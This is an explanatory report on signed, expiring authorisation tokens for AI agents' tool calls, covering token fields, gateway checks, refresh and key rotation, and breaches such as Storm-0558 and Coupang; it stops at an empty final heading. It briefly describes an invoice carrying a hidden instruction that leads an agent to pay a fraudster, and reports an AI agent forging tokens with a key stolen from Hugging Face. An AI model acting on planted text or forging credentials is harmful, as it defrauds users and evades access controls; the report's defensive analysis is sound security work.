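# Signed, expiring authorisation tokens for AI tool actions: key rotation, revocation, replay and recovery after failure

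## What a signed, expiring token does when an AI agent calls a tool

An authorisation token is a short string of text that a program sends with a request as evidence that someone entitled to permit the request has done so. Web services have used such tokens for more than a decade. For example, a person who lets a calendar app read their mail gives the app a token rather than a password. AI agents now use them too. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. Tools are outside software that can pay a bill, send a message, delete a file or book a seat. Each request to a tool, which names an operation and gives its arguments, is a tool call.

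*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share built to take actions. The survey separates the model's choice of a tool from the decision to authorise the call. If the model proposes a payment, for example, another part of the system has to decide whether to allow it, and that decision has to reach the bank in a form nobody can forge. A signed token carries the decision, and its expiry time limits how long the authorisation is valid.

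### One payment, from approval to effect

Suppose a user's agent works through a pile of bills, finds a supplier's invoice for $500 and proposes to pay it. The user reads the name and the amount and approves. Then:

1. The agent's software asks the issuer, the service that creates and signs tokens, for permission to make the payment.
2. The issuer compares the request with its rules and with the user's approval, writes a token, signs it and returns it.
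3. The agent calls the payment tool and attaches the token.
4. The gateway, a checkpoint in front of the tool, verifies the token and lets the call through or refuses it.
5. The provider, in this case the bank, moves the money and sends back a confirmation.

OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *AI Agent Authorization* describes preview software that follows this process closely. The software creates a new token for every tool call, applies its policy rules before signing and again at the gateway, and writes a receipt of the decision before the tool runs. Many other systems let one token cover every call until it expires.

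Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, set out the usual format: a header, a set of named fields and a signature, joined by full stops. The encoding hides nothing, so anyone who gets hold of an unencrypted token can read it. Decoded, the header and fields for the $500 payment might look like this, with plain names where a real token would have web addresses:

```
{ "typ": "at+jwt", "alg": "RS256", "kid": "key-2026-12" }

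{
  "iss": "example-issuer",
  "sub": "user-381",
  "client_id": "billing-agent",
  "aud": "example-payments-gateway",
  "scope": "invoices:pay",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "nbf": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472300,
  "jti": "9f2c61d0"
}
```

The three times are in seconds since the start of 1970. This token takes effect at noon UTC on 5 December 2026 and expires five minutes later.

| Field | What it holds | What could go wrong without it |
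|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The service that created the token | The gateway might accept a token from a service it has no reason to trust |
| sub (subject) | The user whose authority the agent is using | The money might leave the wrong person's account, and the log would name nobody |
| aud (audience) | The gateway that may accept the token | A token for the calendar would also work at the payments gateway |
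| scope | The permitted kinds of operation | A token for reading invoices could pay them |
| iat (issued at) | The time of issue | The gateway could not refuse tokens above a certain age |
| nbf (not before) | The earliest time of use | A token for tomorrow's payment would work today |
| exp (expiry) | The time from which the token is dead | A stolen copy would work indefinitely |
| jti (unique identifier) | A serial number for this one token | The gateway could not easily tell a second presentation from the first |
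| kid (key identifier) | The key that made the signature | After a change of keys, the gateway would have to guess which one to check against |

Jones and colleagues made all their fields optional. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci, 2021) requires seven: issuer, subject, client, audience, issue time, expiry and unique identifier. Neither standard sets a maximum lifetime, the time from issue to expiry, and Bertocci's sample token is valid for about 245 days.

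A larger gap in the sample above is that it omits the supplier and the $500. The scope covers paying invoices in general, so for five minutes the agent could pay a different one. Surapani and colleagues make the same complaint about ordinary email scopes, which permit sending but don't restrict the recipient. An issuer can add fields for the invoice number and the amount, and without them the token isn't tied to one action.

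### What the gateway checks

Bertocci's standard gives the gateway a list of tests. With the not-before time from Jones and colleagues, and two further checks that depend on the particular tool, the sequence runs:

1. Type. The header has to mark the string as an access token. Login tokens look very similar, and this test keeps them out.
2. Issuer. The name must match the expected issuer exactly.
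3. Audience. The gateway must find its own name in the field.
4. Signature. The gateway checks it with the issuer's published key, and refuses any token whose header gives "none" as the signing method.
5. Time. The present moment must fall before the expiry and not before the start.
6. Repeat use. If the token is good for one call only, the gateway looks for its identifier among those it has already accepted.
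7. Permission. The scope, and any extra fields for the amount or the payee, must cover the call that the agent is actually making.

Until the fourth step, the gateway is reading text that anyone could have written. It can reject a token based on the earlier checks, but it cannot rely on any field as a reason to accept the token until it has verified the signature.

The time check needs some leeway because clocks on two machines seldom agree exactly. Both standards allow a small amount, "usually no more than a few minutes". The default in *claims.rs*, a file in the jwt_simple token library for the Rust programming language, is 15 minutes. A gateway that kept this default would accept the sample token until 12:20, so the token would last four times as long as its nominal lifetime.

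### Checking a signature or asking the issuer

RS256, in the sample header, is a public-key signature method. The issuer signs tokens with a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key, which can check signatures but not create them. Once the gateway has fetched the verification key, it can check any number of tokens itself, even while the issuer is offline.

The older method is to look the token up with its issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised a version in which the gateway sends the token to the issuer, which replies whether it is active. The token can be a meaningless random string, because the issuer's database holds all the information that matters. However, every call needs a network round trip, and the gateway cannot decide anything when the issuer is down. Gateways may store the answers for a while to save time, but Richer warns that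 stored answers can go stale.

A signature proves what the issuer decided when it signed the token, while a lookup shows whether the action is authorised now. The difference matters when something changes in between. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the case of a company that approves an invoice and then blocks the vendor. The old approval should no longer authorise the payment, but a token signed before the block would still pass a check of its signature and expiry time. Cancelling the token requires revocation, which means withdrawing its authority before it expires, and this works only if the gateway is notified. Some systems use signatures for routine calls and a lookup for expensive ones.

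### Why agents strain these arrangements

The standards for tokens were developed around ordinary software. A payroll program, for example, makes the same calls every month, and its engineers could list them in advance. Surapani and colleagues contrast this with an agent, which interprets a goal, chooses tools as it works, uses their output to make later choices and hands subtasks to other agents, some of which exist only for a few moments. An agent can also make many calls before a person has read the first notification. The Agentic AI Foundation, the body behind the main protocol for connecting agents to tools, adds that tasks may run for long periods and need further privileges as new information turns up. Because nobody can list every permission an agent will need beforehand, it is tempting to grant too many.

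Agents also read text written by strangers. The supplier's invoice might contain a hidden, false notice that its bank details have changed, and the agent might then request a token to pay the wrong account. If the issuer granted the request, the token would be genuine and the gateway would have no grounds to refuse it. The signature protects the token against tampering after the issuer signs it, but doesn't correct a bad request.

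An agent can also pay the $500 invoice twice without any attack. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a $500 transfer that succeeds although the confirmation never arrives. The agent cannot tell this from a failure, so it replans and asks again. An issuer that tracks only individual tokens signs a new one with a new identifier, and the money is sent twice. The same can happen when an agent restarts after a crash, or when two sub-agents both take on the job.

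Token replay means presenting the same token again to repeat an action or to act in the holder's place. The unique identifier can prevent this, but not the second payment, which arrives with a new token. Xu and colleagues call that failure semantic replay, the use of one approval more often than it allows. *PACE* (2026), a design for policing agents' tool calls, makes a similar distinction in its formal analysis: limiting how often an agent can use a token does not limit how often the outside effect happens.

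Two remedies from elsewhere in computing are idempotency keys and compensation, and both depend on the provider. An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the provider carries it out only once, even if the request is repeated. If both payment requests have the same key, the bank returns the first result and moves no more money. A bank that ignores the key will pay twice, even if the gateway works correctly. Compensation is a second action that reverses the effect of a completed one, such as refunding a payment or cancelling a booking.

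### Compared with a permanent API key

The common but cruder alternative is an API key, a fixed secret that a service gives to a customer. Anyone who presents the key gets in. Surapani and colleagues rate such keys as coarse in scope and say that revoking them is manual and irregular.

| | Permanent API key | Scoped, short-lived token |
|---|---|---|
| What it opens | Usually a whole account or service | The operations in its scope, at one gateway |
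| How long a stolen copy works | Until someone notices and replaces the key | Until expiry |
| How to withdraw it | Replace the key everywhere it is in use | Stop issuing new ones, or revoke the current one |
| What the log can show | That the caller had the key | Which user, which agent and which token |

OpenWallet Foundation Labs says that cutting off a conventional service account takes hours to days. With tokens, a policy change takes effect the next time the agent requests one. The group makes the software and gives no measurements for this comparison, though it is hard to dispute that tokens are faster. The group suggests token lifetimes of 1 to 10 minutes, depending on how slow the tool is.

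A key has one practical advantage over a token, in that it keeps working. A token needs an issuer that is running and reachable, and a long task may outlast the token it started with. A token also gives little protection against a misled agent that stays within the token's scope.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Much of this traffic now passes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. The current version of the standard dates from 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that MCP's software kits were downloaded more than 400 million times a month. In MCP terms, the issuer is an authorisation server, the agent's side is a client, and the tool together with its gateway is an MCP server.

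The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Servers that support it and communicate over HTTP should follow the specification, while those that exchange text directly with a program on the same machine should take their credentials from that machine's settings. Under the specification, a client requesting a token from the issuer must name the server the token is for. It must then send the token with every request to that server, in a header and never in the web address. The server must check that the token was issued for it and refuse any that was not. It returns error 401 for an invalid or expired token and 403 for a valid token with too little scope.

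The protocol is less strict about token lifetimes. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that issuers "should" keep access tokens short-lived. In such documents, "should" allows exceptions for good reason. The text also gives no figure, so an issuer could sign tokens that last a month and still comply.

If the payments server needs to call the bank, it must get a separate token from the bank's own issuer and must not forward the one it received from the agent. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explain why. A forwarded token can bypass limits and monitoring that depend on knowing who is calling, and the bank's log may record the wrong caller. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can also use it at the others.

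These rules deal with tokens that end up at the wrong service, but they don't track how many payments are made. A further change in July makes this gap more noticeable. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the protocol no longer resumes a broken reply, so if the connection drops before the answer arrives, the client must send the call again as a new request with a new request number. A payments server that used this number to spot duplicates would treat the second $500 request as a new instruction. It needs another identifier that stays the same when the call is retried.

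### Six answers to what can go wrong

Engineers disagree about which safeguard to rely on most. Some prefer short lifetimes, the simplest defence against theft, because a stolen token that expires within minutes is of little use. Others would tie the token to one holder and one action, so that a thief cannot use it without the holder's private key and a misled agent cannot use it to pay someone else. Live revocation is for cases where the reason for granting authority no longer holds, such as when the company blocks the vendor after approving the invoice.

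A lasting record of how often each approval has been used is meant to prevent a second payment under a fresh token. Tasks can also fail partway, for example when an invoice has been paid but the delivery it was for can't be booked. A saga handles these failures by pairing each step with a compensation, an action that undoes its effect. Some actions have no compensation, such as sending an email, and a transfer to a fraudster is rarely recovered. The remaining option is to hold such steps for a while before carrying them out, which gives somebody time to notice a mistake.

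## The case for tokens that expire within minutes

A gateway can enforce an expiry time with nothing but the token and a clock. Withdrawing a token early requires somebody to notice a problem and a message to reach every gateway that might accept the token. If a network fault cuts a gateway off from the issuer, tokens still expire there on time, and a thief can't keep a stolen token valid by blocking messages. Expiry also limits how long a stolen token can be used when nobody notices the theft. This is probably the best argument for it, because people are slow to notice leaked credentials and even slower to cancel them.

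*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) measured how slowly owners remove and revoke leaked API keys. The team searched about 10 million websites for keys published by accident, mostly inside JavaScript files, and found 1,748 that still worked, at 14 services including Amazon's cloud, Stripe and OpenAI. On average the keys stayed public for 12 months, and some for five years. Two weeks after the team emailed the owners, half of the exposed keys had disappeared from the websites, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Almost six months after the emails, 660 still worked.

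These were ordinary web credentials, not agents' tokens. The team also left out keys that owners had already replaced by September 2025, so the typical leak may last less than a year. Still, a five-minute token leaked in the same way would almost certainly have expired before anyone found it, whether or not the owner read the email.

### What a stolen token is worth

A thief who copies a token at a random moment can use it for half its lifetime, on average. If the token lasts L seconds and the thief makes r calls per second, that allows rL/2 calls. At 2 calls a second, the thief gets 300 calls from a five-minute token and 3,600 from a one-hour token. Both figures double if the thief copies the token just after issue. Arcade, a company that connects agents to tools, gives 15 minutes as an example of a short lifetime, which would allow an average of 900 calls at the same rate.

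A thief can send calls faster than the agent does, so rL/2 limits the number of calls only if the gateway caps the rate. A stolen five-minute token has an average of 150 seconds left, in which a script sending 100 calls a second could make 15,000. Any leeway for clock differences adds to the remaining time in full. With the 15-minute default in the jwt_simple library, the average rises from 150 seconds to 1,050, and a thief limited to two calls a second could make 2,100 calls instead of 300.

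A few long-lived tokens can undo most of the benefit of short expiry times. Suppose that nine tokens in ten last five minutes and the tenth lasts an hour. Because the hour-long tokens last longer, they make up about 57% of the live tokens at any moment. A thief who copies a live token at random then has 18 minutes on average to use it, compared with 2.5 minutes if every token lasted five minutes.

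The formula also applies only if the intruder copies one token and leaves. An intruder who stays on the agent's machine can copy each new token as it arrives, so expiry starts to help only after the intruder is removed.

### What renewal costs

If N agents each renew once per token lifetime of L seconds, the issuer must sign N/L tokens a second. The table gives the figures for 10,000 agents. The figures in the last column apply if agents renew only when their token expires.

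| Lifetime | Average calls left to a thief, at 2 a second | Tokens the issuer signs per second | Agents that a one-minute issuer outage stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 30 | 333 | All |
| 5 minutes | 300 | 33 | 20% |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 2.8 | 1.7% |
| 24 hours | 86,400 | 0.12 | 0.07% |

Multiplying the thief's calls by the issuer's load gives rN/2, which doesn't depend on L, so for a given number of agents, cutting the thief's calls to a tenth requires ten times as many renewals. The issuer can often handle the extra load. One processor core on an ordinary server can make about a thousand RS256 signatures a second, though the issuer may also have to check its policy and write a log entry for each token.

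Issuer outages are the more serious problem. If the issuer goes down, agents on five-minute tokens stop as their tokens expire, and all of them have stopped within five minutes. When the issuer comes back, thousands of agents request tokens at once, which can bring it down again unless each agent waits a random time before asking.

An agent that renews its token halfway through the token's life always has at least 150 seconds left, so a shorter outage doesn't stop it. However, the issuer must then sign 67 tokens a second, and a thief who copies the agent's newest token can use it for 225 seconds on average, which is enough time for 450 calls. Operators could also let gateways accept expired tokens during an outage, but that would give attackers a reason to cause one.

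### When the task outlasts the token

The agent might need an hour to pay a large pile of bills, but its token lasts five minutes. Gateways normally check the expiry time when a call arrives, so a slow payment that starts in time can finish after the token has expired. The next call gets a 401 error, and the agent needs a new token. It could ask the user again, but few people would accept a request every five minutes, and the user may have gone home.

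The usual solution is a refresh token, a second secret that the agent's software presents only to the issuer, in exchange for a new access token (the kind that goes to the gateway). Because the refresh token never reaches the tools, fewer machines can leak it. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that refresh tokens become particularly important for agents' long-running tasks.

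A refresh token has to last as long as the task, which may take weeks, so it brings back the long-lived secret that short lifetimes were meant to remove. A thief who copies a refresh token can exchange it for one five-minute token after another. If it is valid for 30 days, the thief has 15 days on average to use it, enough for about 2.6 million calls at 2 a second.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires the agent's software to keep refresh tokens confidential in storage and in transit, and to work without one, because the issuer decides whether to provide it. According to separate MCP guidance, a malicious program could register as a client that supports refresh tokens just to get long-lived access. Issuers can respond with reputation checks or a list of approved domains.

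Long tasks also tend to accumulate permissions. When a call needs a scope that the current token lacks, the client should request the new scope together with all those it requested earlier. An hour into a task, the agent's five-minute token may authorise every operation the task has needed so far.

### Replacing the refresh token at each use

The standard defence is to replace the refresh token every time the agent uses it. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) covers this practice in its advice to issuers. Each renewal returns a new access token and a new refresh token, and the issuer keeps a record of the old refresh token, marked as spent.

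Suppose that a thief copies refresh token A:

- If the agent renews first, it receives refresh token B. When the thief presents A, the issuer finds that A is already spent.
- If the thief renews first, the thief receives B. The agent still has A, and presents it at its next renewal.

In both cases the issuer detects that two parties hold the same secret but can't determine which one stole it, so it cancels the whole chain and the agent has to ask the user for authorisation again. Oracle's Access Manager, for example, can detect a reused refresh token and automatically revoke all the refresh tokens it has issued.

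If the thief renews first, the theft goes undetected until the agent's next renewal, up to one token lifetime later. The thief's last access token may then work for up to one more lifetime. With five-minute tokens, the thief has access for at most ten minutes, or 1,200 calls, compared with weeks if the refresh token never changes.

This works only while the agent is still running. Once the task has finished, nobody presents the old token, and the thief can keep renewing until the chain's fixed end date, if the issuer set one. It is safer for the agent's software to cancel the chain when the task ends.

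False alarms are another problem. If the issuer's reply gets lost, the agent retries with its old refresh token, and the issuer can't tell this from theft. The same happens when two sub-agents share a refresh token and renew at the same moment. Some issuers allow for this by accepting the old token for a few extra seconds, but a thief who acts quickly can also use it during that time.

### Attacks on the source of the tokens

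An attacker may not need to steal a token if they can get the issuer to create one. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an AI system for offensive security work, to search GitHub for application secrets. A program uses an application secret like a password to identify itself to an issuer. The attackers' agents then used the compromised applications to carry out various actions inside the affected organisations.

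The attacks are good evidence against leaving permanent secrets in code, particularly now that agents can search for them. They don't show that five-minute access tokens would have helped, because an issuer that accepts a stolen application secret will normally keep signing new tokens for the thief until someone replaces the secret.

Faulty sign-in procedures can have a similar effect. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested 119 servers that used OAuth, the standard procedure for granting tokens to a program on a user's behalf. Every server had at least one flaw, and 96.6% had flaws in the automatic registration of new clients. On some servers, an attacker could register a program with their own return address and trick a user into approving it. The issuer would then send the attacker a one-time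 code to exchange for a token. Expiry helps little here because the attacker may be able to renew the token like any other client.

The team also checked whether servers accepted the same one-time code twice, which would produce extra tokens. The team's method required automatic registration, so all 119 servers tested supported it, and the 96.6% may not hold for OAuth servers in general.

### How many tool servers use expiring tokens

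Many tool servers don't use expiring tokens. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. About 41% had no authentication, 29% used a static token or API key, and 30% used OAuth. Almost half of the servers with authentication therefore relied on static credentials. Most of the servers without authentication that the team sampled appeared to be tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

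Other counts are less favourable. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 internet-facing MCP servers and found that 380 of them, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. Most had either no authentication or a static bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. In the cases the researchers reported to GitHub's security database, the static tokens were often predictable or empty. In 2025, the security company Astrix examined published server code rather than running servers, and found that 53% of servers relied on static keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. The surveys used different samples, so they can't be read as a trend. Their OAuth figures also probably overstate the use of short-lived tokens, because a server can use OAuth and still accept tokens that last for months.

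Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many of the services behind the tools don't support OAuth, so the tool has to ask the user for an API key. Even a server with good access control may then hold a permanent key to the user's account. Anyone who breaks into the server gets that key, which still works after the agent's five-minute token has expired.

Official advice hasn't settled how long tokens should last either. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compared three agent communication protocols. The Agent Communication Protocol recommends short-lived tokens but makes enforcement optional. Google's A2A doesn't enforce expiry, according to the published work the paper relied on for that protocol. CORAL's tokens last 24 hours by default. A thief who stole one at a random point in that period and made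 2 calls a second could make 86,400 calls on average before it expired.

Defaults on hosting platforms may have more effect than recommendations. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) looked at servers hosted by Smithery, a platform whose gateway requires OAuth tokens for all of them. None accepted unauthenticated callers, compared with 35% of the servers hosted elsewhere. The comparison is small, with only seven open servers, but a plausible explanation is that developers on the platform got authentication without having to set it up themselves.

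### Whether a few minutes is short enough

The main objection to relying on expiry is that software can do a lot of damage in a few minutes. A thief needs only one call to send a payment or delete a database, and a stolen five-minute token leaves time for 300 calls on average. For a sense of the pace, Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the hackers' agents attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 systems, and that some of the group's attacks gained privileged access in under three hours.

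Three hours spans 36 five-minute lifetimes, so an intruder who needs that long would have to steal or renew a token many times, unless they found a permanent secret along the way. Expiry also works well against harm that grows with time, such as copying a customer database record by record or sending spam from a company's account, because halving the token's lifetime roughly halves the loss.

But the objection is right for payments and deletions. At 2 calls a second, a token would have to expire after one second to bring the average down to one call. Ten thousand agents would need 10,000 tokens a second, and ordinary clock differences would make the expiry time meaningless. Issuing a separate token for every call would take only twice as many, and each could name the supplier and the amount.

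Very short lifetimes also make accidental double payments a little harder to catch. Suppose a confirmation goes missing and the agent tries again a minute later. A five-minute token has a 20% chance of expiring in that minute, compared with less than 2% for a one-hour token. If it has expired, the retry carries a new token with a new identifier, and a gateway that looks only for repeated identifiers will let the second payment through.

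## Replacing signing keys on schedule and after a theft

Short lifetimes work only if the issuer alone can sign tokens. A thief who has the signing key can create tokens with any expiry time, user, gateway and scope, and can copy the layout from a genuine token. Extra fields that limit a token to one supplier and one amount don't help, because the thief fills those in too.

A thief who steals a five-minute token gets one user's permissions for 150 seconds on average, but a thief who steals a signing key gets every user's permissions at every gateway that trusts the key, until those gateways stop trusting it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) call the key thief's access "virtually unfettered access" in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Galluzzo adds in Fierce Network's *Identity token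 management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that attacks with a stolen key are much harder to detect because the forged tokens look legitimate.

A thief who has the signing key can sign a new short-lived token every few minutes, so a gateway that refuses tokens with suspiciously long lifetimes would not stop them. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an AI agent issued its own valid, short-lived tokens in July 2026, using a signing key it had obtained after breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

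### A scheduled rotation, step by step

Key rotation means replacing the signing key with a new one. Regular rotation limits how long a thief can use a stolen key if nobody has noticed the theft. Gateways keep a cached copy of the issuer's list of verification keys and refresh it from time to time, instead of fetching the list for every call. If the issuer changes keys too abruptly, gateways will therefore refuse genuine tokens.

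Suppose that gateways refresh their lists every hour, tokens last 300 seconds, and gateways allow 60 seconds for clock differences. A rotation that starts at noon then runs as follows:

1. At 12:00 the issuer creates a new pair of keys with a new key identifier. It adds the new verification key to its published list but continues to sign with the old key.
2. The issuer waits an hour. A gateway that fetched the list just before noon won't fetch it again until just before 13:00.
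3. At 13:00 every gateway has both verification keys, and the issuer switches to the new signing key.
4. The issuer waits another 360 seconds. The last token from the old key expires at 13:05, and a gateway whose clock is slow may accept it until 13:06.
5. At 13:06 the issuer removes the old verification key from the list and destroys the old signing key, including any backup copies.

Both verification keys are on the list for the cache time plus the token lifetime plus the clock allowance, which is 3,600 + 300 + 60 = 3,960 seconds, or 66 minutes. With jwt_simple's default clock allowance of 15 minutes, the overlap would be 80 minutes. With 24-hour tokens it would be just over 25 hours, and with tokens as long-lived as Bertocci's sample, the old key would have to stay on the list for eight months.

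Errors in the second step can cause an outage. Logto's *Postmortem* (2026) describes one at the company, which runs sign-in services for other businesses. On 8 January 2026, a cached key list on Logto's own domain did not match the signing key the company had just rotated. For about an hour, some customers' users could not sign in and some token checks failed. Logto fixed this by clearing the cache and going back to the previous signing key. The need to go back is a good reason not to destroy the old key as soon as the new one takes over.

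The wait in the second step also depends on where Logto's cache is. If the issuer's own web servers hold the list for an hour, a gateway can fetch a copy that is already an hour old and keep it for another hour, so the wait should be two hours.

To guard against this, many gateways fetch the list again before refusing a token with an unknown key identifier. They need to limit how often they do so, or anyone could flood the issuer with requests by inventing identifiers.

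### How long to keep one key

Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend a maximum period of use for each key, depending on how much it gives access to. A cloud provider that signs tokens for many customers with shared keys should use each key for at most 30 days. The limit is three months if each customer has separate keys, and a year if an organisation runs the system on its own premises. As with stolen tokens, a thief can use a stolen key for half its maximum period on average, which is 15 days, about six weeks or six months in these three cases.

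These periods are much shorter than the ones NIST generally advises. In *Recommendation for Key Management*, Barker and Barker (2025) suggest a maximum of about one to three years for private signing keys of all kinds, and call their figures rough guidelines. They base the periods mainly on how well an organisation guards its keys, and less on the strength of the mathematics, since an intruder is more likely to get at a key in two years than in one.

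Both NIST documents are drafts from December 2025. Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?* says the 2020 edition of the general guidance remains in force. NIST asked reviewers to comment on the length of the periods for token-signing keys, so those could change. KPMG reports that NIST's guidance for AI agents is still to come.

Barker and Barker warn that changing keys often by hand can increase the risk of exposing one, and that short periods between changes may do more harm than good where an outage would be very damaging and mistakes are likely. Galluzzo and Regenscheid propose automating the process, including the overlap between old and new keys. Automation seems right for a 30-day schedule, because few teams would get the waiting times right by hand every month for years.

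### Storm-0558 and the key from 2016

In May and June 2023, hackers used a Microsoft signing key to forge tokens, which let them read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, and in 503 related personal accounts worldwide. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft, which ran the email service, calls the group Storm-0558 and believes it is based in China.

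The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, found that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft rotated the keys for its consumer accounts manually and infrequently. In 2021 the manual process led to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped rotating those keys altogether. It meant to move them to the automatic system it already used for business accounts, but had not done so by the time of the attack. It also had no alerts to inform staff about the age of its active keys.

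A consumer key should not have given access to government mailboxes. But Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys through a common service, because customers had asked for one, and it did not adequately update the token-checking software to distinguish between them. As a result, the business email system accepted tokens signed with the consumer key.

The State Department, not Microsoft, first noticed the unusual access to the department's mail, on 15 June. The next day, an alert that its staff had written for a mail-access log went off. Customers had to pay extra for that log at the time. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and did not discover that the tokens were forged until 26 June.

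The board rightly concluded that this key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept up manual rotation, finished automating it or set up alerts for old keys. Whether rotation would have stopped the attack depends on how the hackers got the key, and Microsoft could not say how or when they did after investigating 46 hypotheses. It suspects a link with a 2021 break-in by the same group. If the hackers copied the key then and lost access to Microsoft's key storage, rotation would have shut them out long before 2023. If they still had that access, they could have copied the replacement as well.

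The investigation stalled partly because Microsoft lacked the necessary logs. The board recommends that cloud providers log all access to their signing keys and keep the logs while each key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

The decision to stop rotating keys is understandable, because a failed rotation locks out customers at once, whereas an old key causes no visible trouble until somebody steals it. But a company that doesn't practise rotation will have to do it for the first time during a break-in.

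### Coupang and the developer who left

A more recent case involved a developer who worked on the sign-in system at Coupang, South Korea's leading online retailer, and left in November 2024. The Star's *South Korea blames Coupang data breach on management failure, not sophisticated attack* (2026) reports that the government accused the developer of stealing a signing key, which Coupang failed to invalidate promptly after the departure. According to Digital Today, the former employee tested forged login tokens from 5 to 20 January 2025 and began collecting data on a large scale on 14 April.

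The forged tokens gave access to customers' accounts without a normal login. Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Data Leak of Around 33.67 Million Records* says investigators blamed poor procedures for replacing keys when staff leave, and a gateway that did not check whether Coupang had issued a token. They also found that a current developer was storing a signing key on a laptop, against company rules. In June 2026 the privacy regulator fined Coupang a record $409 million. Fortune's *South Korea fines Coupang record 409 million for data breach* (2026) quotes the regulator's chairperson as blaming negligent management rather than sophisticated hacking.

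The dates allow a rough test of NIST's recommended periods. Suppose the developer copied a brand-new key on the last day of November and could not get its successor. With a 30-day limit, the key would have expired before the January tests. A three-month limit might have allowed the tests but would have prevented the large-scale theft in April, and a one-year limit could have allowed both. Coupang would have done better still to rotate the key the day the developer left, regardless of the schedule.

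### An emergency rotation

When an issuer knows that a thief has its signing key, the orderly procedure is too slow. In the example above, the old verification key would stay on the published list for 66 minutes and in some gateways' caches for another hour, so the thief could forge tokens for up to 126 minutes.

The issuer can instead remove the old key and start signing with a new one at once. The result depends on whether a gateway has fetched the new list:

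| Token that arrives | Gateway with the new list | Gateway with a stale list |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, signed with the old key | Refuses it | Accepts it |
| Forged with the old key | Refuses it | Accepts it |
| Genuine, signed with the new key | Accepts it | Refuses it, or fetches the list again |

For up to an hour, some gateways may accept the thief's tokens and refuse the agents' new ones. Fetching the key list again when an unknown key identifier arrives would solve both problems, provided that the gateway replaces its old list rather than adding to it. But the thief's tokens don't trigger a fetch, because they carry the old key's identifier, which the gateway already has. The fetch happens only once a genuine new token arrives.

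The operator can close this gap with a forced refresh, which makes every gateway discard its cached list and fetch the new one immediately. Microsoft did something similar in June 2023, when it invalidated the stolen key and cleared related cached data from its other systems. The hackers turned to phishing almost at once, which Microsoft took as a sign that they had lost access. An operator can't force a refresh on gateways that other companies run, so those may keep accepting a stolen key until their cached lists expire.

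A shorter cache time helps with both scheduled rotation and theft. If gateways refresh the key list every five minutes, they stop accepting a removed key within five minutes, and the overlap in a scheduled rotation falls from 66 minutes to 11. A thousand gateways would make only about three requests a second. But a gateway can't check any tokens if the list is unavailable for more than five minutes. If it keeps using the old list then, an attacker who can block the refresh can keep a stolen key usable.

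Issuers can also prepare a spare key pair. They publish its verification key in advance, so every gateway already has it if the current signing key is stolen. They store the spare signing key securely in a separate place, because a thief would probably take both signing keys if they were on the same machine.

The disruption to honest agents is fairly small when tokens are short-lived. All 10,000 agents in the earlier example would need new tokens at once, which one processor core could sign in about ten seconds. Agents in the middle of a payment need more care, because a retry under a new token could make the payment twice.

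### Limiting what one key can do

An issuer can limit the damage from a stolen key by using separate keys for separate purposes. One key could sign tokens for reading calendars and another for payments. A thief with the calendar key then can't authorise payments, and replacing that key in an emergency doesn't interrupt them. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend giving each key the narrowest reasonable scope, such as a single customer.

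The Microsoft case shows that separate keys help only if gateways enforce the separation. The payments gateway has to reject a token signed with a calendar key, even though the signature is correct and the same issuer published the key. Separate keys also mean more rotations. A provider with 200 customers and one shared key would rotate it 12 times a year under NIST's monthly limit, while one key per customer, replaced every three months, would take 800 rotations a year.

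Hardware can make a key much harder to steal. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores the signing key and signs with it internally, so the issuer's software never handles the key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft requires these modules for US government systems in the highest risk category and some form of hardware protection for systems in the middle category. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that traditional modules may not be practical at every scale, but still wants providers to isolate their keys.

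If a module holds the signing key, an intruder who controls the issuer can still ask it for signatures but can't copy the key. Once the operator regains control of the issuer, the intruder can't forge any more tokens, though those already forged can be used until they expire. The module can also log each signature, so investigators can compare its log with the issuer's own records.

### What OpenPort asks for

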